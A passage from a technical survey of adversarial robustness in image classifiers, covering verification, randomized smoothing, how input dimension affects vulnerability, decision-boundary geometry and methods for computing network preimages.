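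Errors in the software can also make a proof unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding can make a verifier and the program that runs the network compute slightly different scores for the same image, which causes problems near the boundary. The organisers accepted counterexamples whose scores missed the requirement by up to 0.0001, but didn't use them to overrule another tool's proof. They hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

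### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Its certified radius depends only on how often each label occurs, so finding it does not require analysing the network.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 per entry, and the network labels 90% of noisy copies "ship" and 10% "plane". In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to the image's movement, which makes the "ship" share fall fastest. For 90% of noisy copies to fall on the "ship" side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving the image by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where the two labels are equally common. For any shorter movement, "ship" is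 still the more common label.

In general, if the most common label has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Here Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The radius of 0.64 is a lower bound on the minimum perturbation for the smoothed classifier, but not for the network inside it. The network classifies one in ten noisy copies as a plane, and there could be a small region of "plane" images right next to the original. An attacker could reach that region with a tiny perturbation and fool the network, but the region would contain too few of the noisy copies to change the smoothed classifier's vote.

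The probabilities are also estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "ship", the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 0.55 instead of 0.64. If all 1,000 get that label, the radius is about 1.23, and if all of 100,000 copies do, it is still only 1.9. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. But the method works for a network of any size or design, because it needs only the network's labels.

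## Random noise, worst-case noise and the number of pixels

An image can keep its label under heavy random noise and still lie very close to the decision boundary. When the image has many pixels, almost none of the random noise points towards the boundary, whereas a worst-case perturbation points straight at it.

### The factor of √d

Take a linear classifier g(x) = w·x + b with d input values, whose boundary is at distance r = |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂ from x. Now move a distance t in a random direction v of length 1. If c is the cosine of the angle between v and w, the score changes by t‖w‖₂c, and it reaches zero when

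|t| = |g(x)| / (‖w‖₂ |c|) = r / |c|.

In coordinates whose first axis points along w, c is the first entry of v. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of c² is 1/d. A typical |c| is therefore about 1/√d, and a typical random direction reaches the boundary at a distance of about √d · r.

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 entries, so the factor is about 388. Noise 388 times as long as the minimum perturbation changes each entry by about r, the length of that perturbation. The average DDN perturbation on ImageNet had a length of 0.36, so for a flat boundary the matching random noise would change each entry by about 0.36, more than a third of the range from black to white. Noise only ten times as long as the minimum perturbation would cross a flat boundary less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries.

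*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives this √d result for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to partly random noise, where the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. They found that the factor becomes √(d/m). An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum.

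### When the boundary curves

A little curvature matters a great deal here, because random noise has to travel so far sideways. Suppose the boundary bends towards the image with radius R. After a distance t, typical noise has moved t/√d towards the boundary, and the boundary has bent t²/(2R) towards the image. They meet when

t/√d + t²/(2R) = r.

If R = dr/2, the solution is t = 0.62√d · r, and the factor for the photograph falls from 388 to 240. The radius of this boundary is still 75,000 times its distance from the image, so it would look flat in any close-up. If the boundary bends away from the image with the same radius, the second term becomes negative and the equation has no solution, so typical noise never crosses the boundary, however strong it is.

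Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature at a point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on one side of it. They prove that, for nonlinear classifiers, the factor stays close to √(d/m) if the radius of this ball is everywhere at least 5dr/m times a constant that is near 1 for large m. For fully random noise in a photograph, this condition requires a radius of more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary.

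They tested the formula on four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average perturbation was within 10% of the prediction. These results strongly support the formula for factors of up to 10, but they don't test the factor of 388.

### What a noise test can miss

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared random and worst-case noise in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs, they trained a small convolutional network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two pre-trained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. They ran a gradient attack on each image. If it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, with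 lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the adversarial one.

The table gives the share of these vulnerable test images that the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. For the first three sets, this share is the median over pairs of classes. The last column shows what a flat boundary would give at 10 times the length.

| Test set | Vulnerable to the attack | 2× | 5× | 10× | Flat boundary, 10× |
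|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% | 0% |

On ImageNet, noise ten times as long as a known adversarial perturbation failed on more than 97% of the vulnerable images, even with 2,000 attempts for each. The flat model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In four of the five rows, noise succeeded far more often than the model predicts. One likely reason is that the attack measured the distance to the boundary along a single direction, so the true minimum was shorter and the noise was more than ten times that minimum. Boundaries that bend towards the images would have the same effect. On Fashion-MNIST, noise succeeded less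 often than predicted, as would happen if many boundaries bend away from the images.

If a noisy copy of an image gets a different label, the length of the noise is an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, though usually a poor one. If 2,000 noisy copies all keep the label, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of such copies would change it. For a flat boundary and a 224 × 224 photograph, this would put the minimum perturbation above about 1/130 of the noise's length. For a boundary of unknown shape, it gives no lower bound, because a small region with another label could lie right next to the image.

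Noise was no better as a defence. When Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy fell a lot and vulnerability to attacks hardly changed. They also criticise certification methods that use noise, arguing that finding even one misclassified noisy copy of an image may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. This is a fair objection to using noise to search for adversarial examples, but it doesn't affect the certificate from randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on finding a misclassified copy.

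### Do more pixels bring the boundary closer?

The factor of √d compares random and worst-case noise at one image size. Whether images become more vulnerable to worst-case noise as they gain pixels is a separate question, and a disputed one. Enlarging an image also lengthens a perturbation, so a fair comparison between sizes has to correct for this. If each pixel becomes a b × b block of copies, the same visible change has b times the ℓ2 length.

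The dispute goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour in high dimensions. Changing each of n pixels by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises a linear score by εn times the average absolute weight, so tiny changes to enough pixels add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with n, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. They trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. Both versions had a 2.7% error rate. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, close to the 33 that enlargement alone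 would give.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) agree that vulnerability grows with dimension but correct the rate. Networks usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, which stops the scores from growing with d. A worst-case change of ε per pixel then shifts the score by about εd/√d = ε√d. They prove that this √d growth holds at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, almost regardless of design.

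To see whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines the effect of a small ℓ∞ attack, rose linearly with √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this trend and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

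Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked instead what the best possible classifier could achieve. Suppose the images of a class have a probability density of at most U within the cube of valid pixel values, and the classifier gives that label to no more than half the cube. They prove that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of another label with probability at least

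1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and more than 99% of them would be misclassified or within ℓ2 distance 1 of the boundary. That would be true for any number of pixels, even in a large image, where a perturbation of length 1 is practically invisible.

Real images are not spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The more similar they are, the larger U becomes and the weaker the guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with "big MNIST", in which each pixel becomes a b × b block of copies. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, the same factor by which enlargement increases the distance between any two images. One half of the argument uses a classifier for large images that averages each block and passes the result to a classifier for small ones.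 Averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b, so fooling the large classifier takes a perturbation at least b times as large as fooling the small one.

Their experiments agree with those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. With ordinary training, classifiers for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the robustness–perturbation curve was twice as wide at 56 × 56 as at 28 × 28, and twice as wide again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than those for 56 × 56 digits with either kind of training, although the images have almost the same dimension (3,072 entries for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the digits).

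The two groups disagree more about the cause of the fragility than about the facts. Extra pixels that carry no new information don't force a classifier to be fragile, but ordinary training still makes it more fragile. Extra pixels that add real detail can help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, on a 12-class set of 256 × 256 photographs, adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken copies, even though vulnerability still rose with size.

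### Evidence from higher resolutions

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) compared attacks at two resolutions on a single network. The network, a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, was used to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from similar images in CIFAR-10. It takes 384 × 384 inputs, so the 32 × 32 images have to be enlarged first. One attack changed the enlarged image, and the other changed the original using a gradient computed back through the enlargement. Both could change each pixel value by up to 1/255.

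Each result below is the probability that the detector ranks a random pair of images, one from each set, in the right order. Guessing would give 50%. The two scores measure how far an image lies from the training data in different ways.

| Detection score | No attack | Attack at 32 × 32 | Attack at 384 × 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 93.1% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 90.1% | 71.8% |

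The attack at 384 × 384 has 144 times as many values to change as the smaller attack. It can also make essentially every change that the smaller attack can, because ordinary linear enlargement doesn't increase the largest change. A perfect attack could therefore never do worse at the higher resolution. The experiment measured the size of the advantage, which is very large. It didn't test whether a network trained on larger images would be more vulnerable, since the network was the same in both cases.

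Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, address that question more directly. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and attacked various networks, including some designed to be robust. The distortion needed for a given success rate was steadily lower at higher resolutions. Targeted attacks needed only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and this gap also narrowed as resolution rose.

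They also found that each class's share of the cube shrinks exponentially as pixels are added. The bound U then grows so fast that the guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues becomes vacuous. Higher resolution seems to make real classifiers easier to fool, but the geometry of evenly spread images can't be the reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the networks.

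### Tilted and dimpled boundaries

Two geometric explanations start from the observation that natural images fill only a thin sheet in the space of possible images. The classifier has to separate the classes on the sheet, but training hardly constrains where the boundary lies elsewhere.

Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary tilts until it lies almost along the sheet. Suppose all images of one class are at (1, 0) and all images of the other are at (−1, 0), so that x₂ never varies. The classifiers g(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ both label every image correctly. The first classifier's boundary is at distance 1 from both points, while the second's is at distance 1/√101 ≈ 0.1. The tilt brings the boundary about ten times closer without changing how any training or test image is classified.

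Under this explanation, linear classifiers can have the problem but don't have to, and regularisation, which penalises unnecessary weights, should reduce it. Tanay and Griffin gave an example without the problem, using 100 × 100 images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and reaching its boundary requires turning the whole right half grey, an ℓ2 change of about 35. The heavily regularised linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested also fits the explanation, since it had the most distant boundary of their six MNIST classifiers.

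Tilting may also explain the results with copied pixels. In a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, each update adds multiples of training images to the weights. If every pixel is an 8 × 8 block of copies, the 64 weights in a block change by the same amount, so the random differences between their starting values remain. These differences have no effect on enlarged images, because the pixels in each block are identical, but an attacker can exploit the differences by changing the pixels separately. Regularisation shrinks the differences, which would explain why the support vector machine did not get worse with size. Deep networks are more complicated, so for them this is at most part of the explanation.

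The dimpled manifold hypothesis, which Sutton and colleagues credit to Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2022), relies on curvature instead. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole sheet of images. It then bends into shallow dimples, going to one side of the sheet around images of one class and to the other side around images of another. Each image ends up a short distance from the boundary, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the sheet.

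Both explanations predict that the shortest perturbations lead off the sheet, and that perturbations confined to it must be much longer. Only dimples require a curved boundary. Linear classifiers are vulnerable even though their boundaries are flat, which supports the tilting explanation, at least for them, since a flat boundary can still tilt. For deep networks, the dimpled model also makes a prediction about the order of events in training.

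### How the distance changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the decision boundary after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. The decline continued even when the error rate was barely changing. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

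Adversarial training preserved the distance to the decision boundary much better in the same kind of network. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance even rose slightly during training and ended nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The smaller distance under ordinary training was therefore not due to a lack of network capacity.

Mickisch and colleagues also doubt that overfitting caused the decline, because the distance fell while test accuracy was still improving. This is evidence against overfitting in the usual sense, but not against tilting, which can bring the boundary closer without reducing accuracy. The initial jump is harder to reconcile with a boundary that first moves towards the images, although measuring once per epoch could miss a brief early phase. Part of the decline could also occur because DeepFool works better on later networks, and Mickisch and colleagues recommend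 checking with other attacks or formal verification.

With both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. A short distance can therefore suggest that a label is wrong, much as in the MiniFool test on MNIST digits.

### The amount of boundary near the data

Distance describes only the nearest point of the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues measure how much boundary a region contains, which they call the boundary's volume. In two dimensions this is the length of a curve, and in three dimensions it is the area of a surface. A thin layer extending ε on each side of the boundary has a volume of about 2ε times that amount. They therefore pick 100,000 random points in a region and use the fast gradient sign method to estimate what share lies within ε of the boundary.

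The attack measures distance in ℓ∞, but the formula for the layer requires ℓ2. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the ratio of ℓ2 to ℓ∞ distance is nearly constant in high dimensions, and they put it at about 0.80. That can't be right, because the ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. The linear formula gives a ratio of about √(2n/π) for n inputs, or 44 for CIFAR-10. The error doesn't affect their comparisons, which are all between networks with the same number of inputs, but it would distort a comparison between image sizes.

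They trained networks with different rates of dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. For convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, it was smallest at rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5. Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern.

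These results are about accuracy, and the sampling method makes it risky to extend them to robustness. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the random points differed from a training image by up to 0.05 in each entry, so a typical point was at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. The shortest adversarial perturbations for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are about a tenth as long. A network could therefore have very little decision boundary around these random points and still have some very close to the images themselves.

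## Preimages of a neural network

A verifier takes one image and one distance at a time and checks whether any image within that distance has a different label. If we knew the whole preimage of each label, we could check this for every image and every distance.

### Working backwards through the layers

An image has label i when its score fᵢ is at least as large as every other score. Each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the scores, so the scores that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron, or a polytope if the set is bounded. To find every image with label i, we start from this polyhedron and go back through the network one layer at a time. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes the two steps this takes.

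An affine layer computes y = Wx + b. If the allowed outputs are those with Cy ≤ d, substituting for y gives

CWx ≤ d − Cb,

which is another polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. W doesn't need to have an inverse.

A ReLU layer splits the polyhedron into one polyhedron for each pattern of on and off units. To find each one, we replace the outputs of the on units with their inputs and the outputs of the off units with zero, then add the inequalities that make the pattern hold. A layer of n units can turn one polyhedron into 2ⁿ, though many may be empty.

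Take the small network g(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2 and the outputs g ≥ 0. The last layer adds the outputs of the two units and subtracts 2, so those outputs must sum to at least 2. Going back through the ReLUs gives three polyhedra:

- Both units on: x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.
- Only the second on: x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 2.
- Only the first on: x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 2.

The preimage is the union of these three pieces. Their distances from (−0.2, 0.5) are 1.202, 1.5 and 2.256, as found earlier. All three extend to infinity, but for an image classifier we would keep only the part of the preimage within the valid range of pixel values.

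A preimage can also show how a network behaves far from its training data. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to compute x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. The correct inputs are those from −45.8 to −44.7 and from 44.7 to 45.8, but the network's preimage ran from −80.9 to −77.4 and from 68.5 to 71.5. Forets and Schilling also proved that the network never outputs a negative number by showing that the preimage of the outputs y ≤ 0 was empty.

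### What an exact preimage costs

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) applies this method to networks that advise pilots. The inputs are the two coordinates of another aircraft and its angle of approach. The output is one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

An earlier safety analysis had divided the input space into cells and used a verifier to find which instructions could occur in each. A cell that straddles a decision boundary gets more than one instruction, so the analysis includes flight paths that can't happen. Matoba and Fleuret estimated how common such cells are on an evenly spaced grid. With 40 divisions per input, 5.1% of cells had corners with different instructions, and with 200 divisions 1.0% did. Reducing the share fivefold therefore took 125 times as many cells. On an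 image with 3,072 entries, cutting each entry's range in half would create 2³⁰⁷² cells. An exact preimage avoids the problem because its pieces end at the boundary.

Matoba and Fleuret's published map of the five regions uses a network with 16 hidden units and a fixed angle of approach, which leaves two inputs. Sixteen units have 65,536 on–off patterns, all of which can occur when there are 16 or more inputs. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 pieces. The small number of inputs therefore helped limit the patterns as much as the small number of units.

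The same formulas cover many image classifiers. Convolution and average pooling are linear, max pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs, and the final softmax doesn't change which label scores highest. The number of pieces makes the method impractical. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on a parking controller with two inputs and 20 hidden units. The method took 53 minutes on average to produce preimages made of only 13 polytopes. It took 106 minutes on a set of aircraft networks and could not handle controllers with two layers of 64 units.

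Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022), in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, give an even worse estimate. Their method solves up to 2^S systems of inequalities, where S is the total number of units in the hidden and output layers. It solves each system by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by pairing every lower bound on it with every upper bound. Removing a variable from sixteen inequalities, half of each kind, leaves 8 × 8 = 64. If the split stays even, two more eliminations give 1,024 and then 262,144. The running time is therefore doubly exponential, and Nancy and colleagues conclude that the method can't be used on large networks unless it computes only part of the preimage.

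The second exponential comes from choosing an algorithm that eliminates variables. Linear programming can check whether a polyhedron is empty, or find its nearest point to x, without doing so, but the exponential number of patterns remains. Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage is only about as hard as one exact verification. That may be true in the worst case, but in practice a verifier can stop at the first counterexample or discard a whole branch with one rough bound, while a preimage computation has to keep every nonempty piece.

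### Sets inside and around the preimage

Approximate methods look for a simpler set that lies entirely inside the preimage or entirely encloses it. Either kind gives a bound on d(x), the distance from x to the union P of the wrong labels' preimages. If A lies inside P, the nearest point of A is a misclassified image, and P can't be farther away than that. If B encloses P, every misclassified image is in B, so none can be nearer than B is. Hence

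dist(x, B) ≤ d(x) ≤ dist(x, A).

An inner set for one wrong label is enough for the upper bound, but the lower bound requires an outer set for every wrong label. Alternatively, we can get a lower bound by finding a set that contains x and lies inside the preimage of x's label, then measuring the distance from x to the edge of that set.

In the small network, every point outside the square that extends 1.5 from x = (−0.2, 0.5) in each direction is more than 1.5 away from x. Within the square, linear relaxation bounds g between two linear functions. The lower one can be x₁ + x₂ − 2, so the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 is an inner set, at distance 1.202 from x. The upper one gives the outer set 0.43x₁ + 0.67x₂ ≥ 0.60, at distance 0.44. The minimum perturbation is therefore between 0.44 and 1.202.

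*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that improves outer sets by working backwards from the output as well as forwards from the input. In the square, x₁ is at most 1.3, so the first unit contributes at most 1.3. If g ≥ 0, the second unit must contribute at least 0.7, so it is on. We can then replace its relaxation with its exact value, which shrinks the outer set to 0.43x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.26 and raises the lower bound from 0.44 to 0.78. In a deep network, tighter bounds on one layer help tighten the others, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly.

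No convex outer set can give a lower bound above 0.78 here, because this one is already the smallest convex set around the part of the preimage in the square. Without the square, any convex outer set would contain x and give a lower bound of zero, since x lies midway between (−2.4, 2) and (2, −1), which are both in the preimage. Splitting the square where x₁ changes sign raises the lower bound to 1.202.

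INVPROP's largest gain was on a controller with a two-dimensional state, where Kotha and colleagues enclosed the states that would lead to a collision ten steps later. Compared with the true preimage, the best earlier method's set was 4,021 times as large and INVPROP's was 1.46 times as large. INVPROP took 18 seconds instead of 43. The gain was much smaller on images, in a test that used a detector with 167,000 neurons and 52 × 52 colour images. Of the test's problems, 116 needed more than a quick first check. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 48 of these within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP brought the total to 54. Each proof covered only a small neighbourhood of inputs rather than a whole preimage. For inputs with many dimensions, Kotha and colleagues recommend using plain boxes to enclose the preimage.

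Zhang and colleagues' tool, PREMAP, produces both inner and outer sets as unions of non-overlapping polytopes. It computes linear bounds, splits the region where the approximation is worst, and repeats. On the parking controller, it covered 95% of the preimage from inside with four polytopes in about one second, while the exact method took 53 minutes. For an MNIST network with 600 hidden units and changes of up to 0.07 per pixel, it covered 76% of the perturbations that leave the label correct with 40 polytopes in 29 seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75%.

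*PREMAP2*, the successor introduced in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extends the method to convolutional networks. Its main improvements are better rules for choosing which ReLU to split and shortcuts that settle easy branches early. The tests used 32 × 32 traffic signs on which a small rectangular patch could take any colours. The table gives the share of runs in which each tool's inner approximation covered at least 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. "Hard" runs are those that at least one tool couldn't finish without splitting. ProbSpec, another preimage tool, splits only the inputs.

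| Tool | Fully connected, all | Fully connected, hard | Convolutional, all | Convolutional, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 29% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% | 70% | 68% |

This is progress, but the patches measured at most 6 × 6 pixels, so at most 108 of the 3,072 entries could vary.

Covering a large share of the volume also doesn't guarantee a good bound on distance. In a cube of permitted changes to all 3,072 entries, the changes that use less than 99% of the budget make up about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, so an inner set could cover 90% of the adversarial images in the cube and still miss all the near ones. The same caution applies to an MNIST result from Zhang and colleagues. At a budget of 0.04, α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took three seconds to find polytopes, proven to contain only correctly classified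 images, that covered 100% of the region. But they measured the coverage by sampling, which could easily miss a small adversarial region, so the result doesn't prove that the polytopes cover the whole region.

### What a whole set adds to one adversarial image

A single adversarial image proves that a region contains at least one error. A preimage can also give the share of the region that is misclassified. In the square around x, which has area 9, the points with g > 0 form a triangle of area 0.845, so about 9% of the square has the other label. An attack that returned (0.65, 1.35) would give the right distance but not this share.

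PREMAP2 can estimate such shares for patches. In one test, the researchers moved a 4 × 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and estimated, for each position, the share of all possible patches that would change the label. The share was highest near the digit 5. These estimates could help to find which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but they are a poor guide to the worst case, because most of the possible patches are random colours and an attacker needs only one that works.

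A set can also show how much an adversarial image can change and still fool the network. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) build boxes that contain only adversarial images. Their method, PARADE, runs an ordinary attack many times and fits a box around the results. A verifier then checks whether the network gives every image in the box the attacker's label. If the proof fails, PARADE uses the verifier's linear bound to decide which sides of the box to move inwards, and tries again. For a CIFAR-10 network, PARADE found boxes with some 10⁵⁷³ adversarial images in about two minutes.

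A box containing that many images may be hardly thicker than the rounding in an image file. If 1,904 of the 3,072 entries could each take two neighbouring brightness levels and the rest were fixed, there would already be 2¹⁹⁰⁴ ≈ 10⁵⁷³ images. Such a box is still useful, because an image well inside an adversarial region is more likely to stay adversarial when it is changed slightly. Dimitrov and colleagues found that their boxes were much more effective against randomized smoothing than the individual attacks they had started from.

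### Finding one member of a preimage

It takes far less computation to find a single image with a given output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, did this to study what each layer retains about a picture. If Φ(x) is the output of a chosen layer and Φ₀ is its output for some photograph, they use gradient descent to minimise

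R(x) + C · ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖².

The first term, R, penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which favours natural-looking images. The second term makes the layer's output match the target. The method produced recognisable reconstructions of the original photograph even from the 1,000 numbers of a network's last layer.

Without R, the search might return almost anything. A classifier that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 scores discards most of the information. In each region where a ReLU network of this size is linear, we can change the image in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any score. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

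These directions also explain why a large, visible change can leave the label unchanged. In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (2019), Li, Zhang and Malik looked for different images that produce the same outputs at some layer, and therefore at every later one. An image matches a target image's outputs at a layer if every unit that is on for the target receives exactly the same input and every unit that is off stays off. In the small network, the first unit is off at (−0.2, 0.5) and the second outputs 0.5. Every point with x₂ = 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 0 gives the same two outputs, including the distant point (−50, 0.5).

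Li and colleagues prove that if a layer has d inputs and N₊ < d of its units are on, the matching inputs form a convex set of at least d − N₊ dimensions. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) describes the same set as the intersection of a flat subspace with one half-space for each unit that is off.

To find such sets in practice, Li and colleagues searched for a few corner images that matched the target approximately, then mixed them at random. On MNIST, one search started from a digit that wasn't a 7 and matched it to an image of a 7. The corners didn't look like 7s, but the network labeled all 2,000 mixtures as 7s, with a confidence of 1.0. Mixtures for an ImageNet classifier gave similar results. In another ImageNet test, they built the images from patches of real photographs to make the differences easier to see. The classifier labeled images that started from a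 church as cleavers, with an average confidence of 0.80.

Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, deliberately left out any preference for natural images. One of their methods starts from a random image and adjusts it with a root-finding algorithm until the network gives the desired class probabilities. It works on any architecture, including transformers, which the polyhedron method can't handle because they aren't piecewise linear. The other method works backward through the network. For each layer, it computes an input that gives the required output, then adds a random vector from the layer's null space, the set of input changes that the layer's weights map to zero. For a single layer from 784 pixels to ten scores, that space has at least 774 dimensions.

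The experiments covered five MNIST networks, two of them transformers, and produced images for all ten digits on each. Each network assigned its images a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. For the single-layer network, the images looked a little like digits, but for the deeper networks they looked like noise. This happened even with the most accurate network, a version of the vision transformer DINOv3 that classified 99.8% of validation images correctly.

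A classifier with ten labels and no option to reject an image must assign every possible image to one of ten regions, so at least one region contains at least a tenth of all possible images, and nearly all of those are noise. Training determines the labels of digits and similar pictures, but the rest of each region depends on how the network happens to extend its scores to images unlike its training data.

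Pattichis and colleagues say that their backward method can generate all the images with a given output. I doubt this is true for networks with several layers, because the method may require an output that a layer can't produce. Their algorithm checks for this at the end and returns an error. Neither method has a step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so a solution may not be a valid image.

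A noise image of this kind gives only a very loose upper bound on the distance from a photograph to the boundary. A search could start from it, but a label-only attack can usually find a starting point by trying random images.

### Why inverting the network adds no pixels

Every image in a classifier's preimage has the classifier's input size, whether it comes from an exact polyhedron, a PARADE box or gradient descent. Inverting the network therefore can't add resolution, though it can seem to, perhaps because it turns a few scores into many pixel values.

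Some networks accept images of several sizes, but the argument still holds because each input size defines a separate function with its own preimages. Inverting the 448 × 448 version gives 448 × 448 images, and the network takes in every pixel. Enlarging a finished adversarial image with photo software doesn't help either, because the image must then be resized before it reaches the network, and whether it still fools the network depends on that step. To get an adversarial image with more pixels than the network takes in, an attacker has to invert the resizing step.

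Network preimages can describe the adversarial region in more detail, although every image would have the same number of pixels. With a full list of the polyhedra that make up the region, an attacker could find the nearest adversarial image in any of the usual norms without getting stuck at a local minimum. The attacker could also look for an especially smooth image, or one far enough from the boundary to survive noise and rounding. A defender could use the same list to prove that no closer adversarial image exists. This would make the list more valuable than a collection of separate attack results.

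Nobody can compute such a list for a realistic image classifier. The exact method took most of an hour on a network with 20 hidden units, and the first layer alone of the convolutional network in the PREMAP2 tests has 28,800. The approximate tools limit the region to a small patch or a narrow range of brightness, and even then PREMAP2 failed to finish 30% of its inner approximations for that network. An ordinary image file can't record differences in brightness smaller than 1/255, so some of the extra detail would also be lost when the attacker saved the image. Fooling the classifier takes only one member of the preimage, and a gradient attack finds one with far less computation.

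## Full-size adversarial images from preimages of the resizing step

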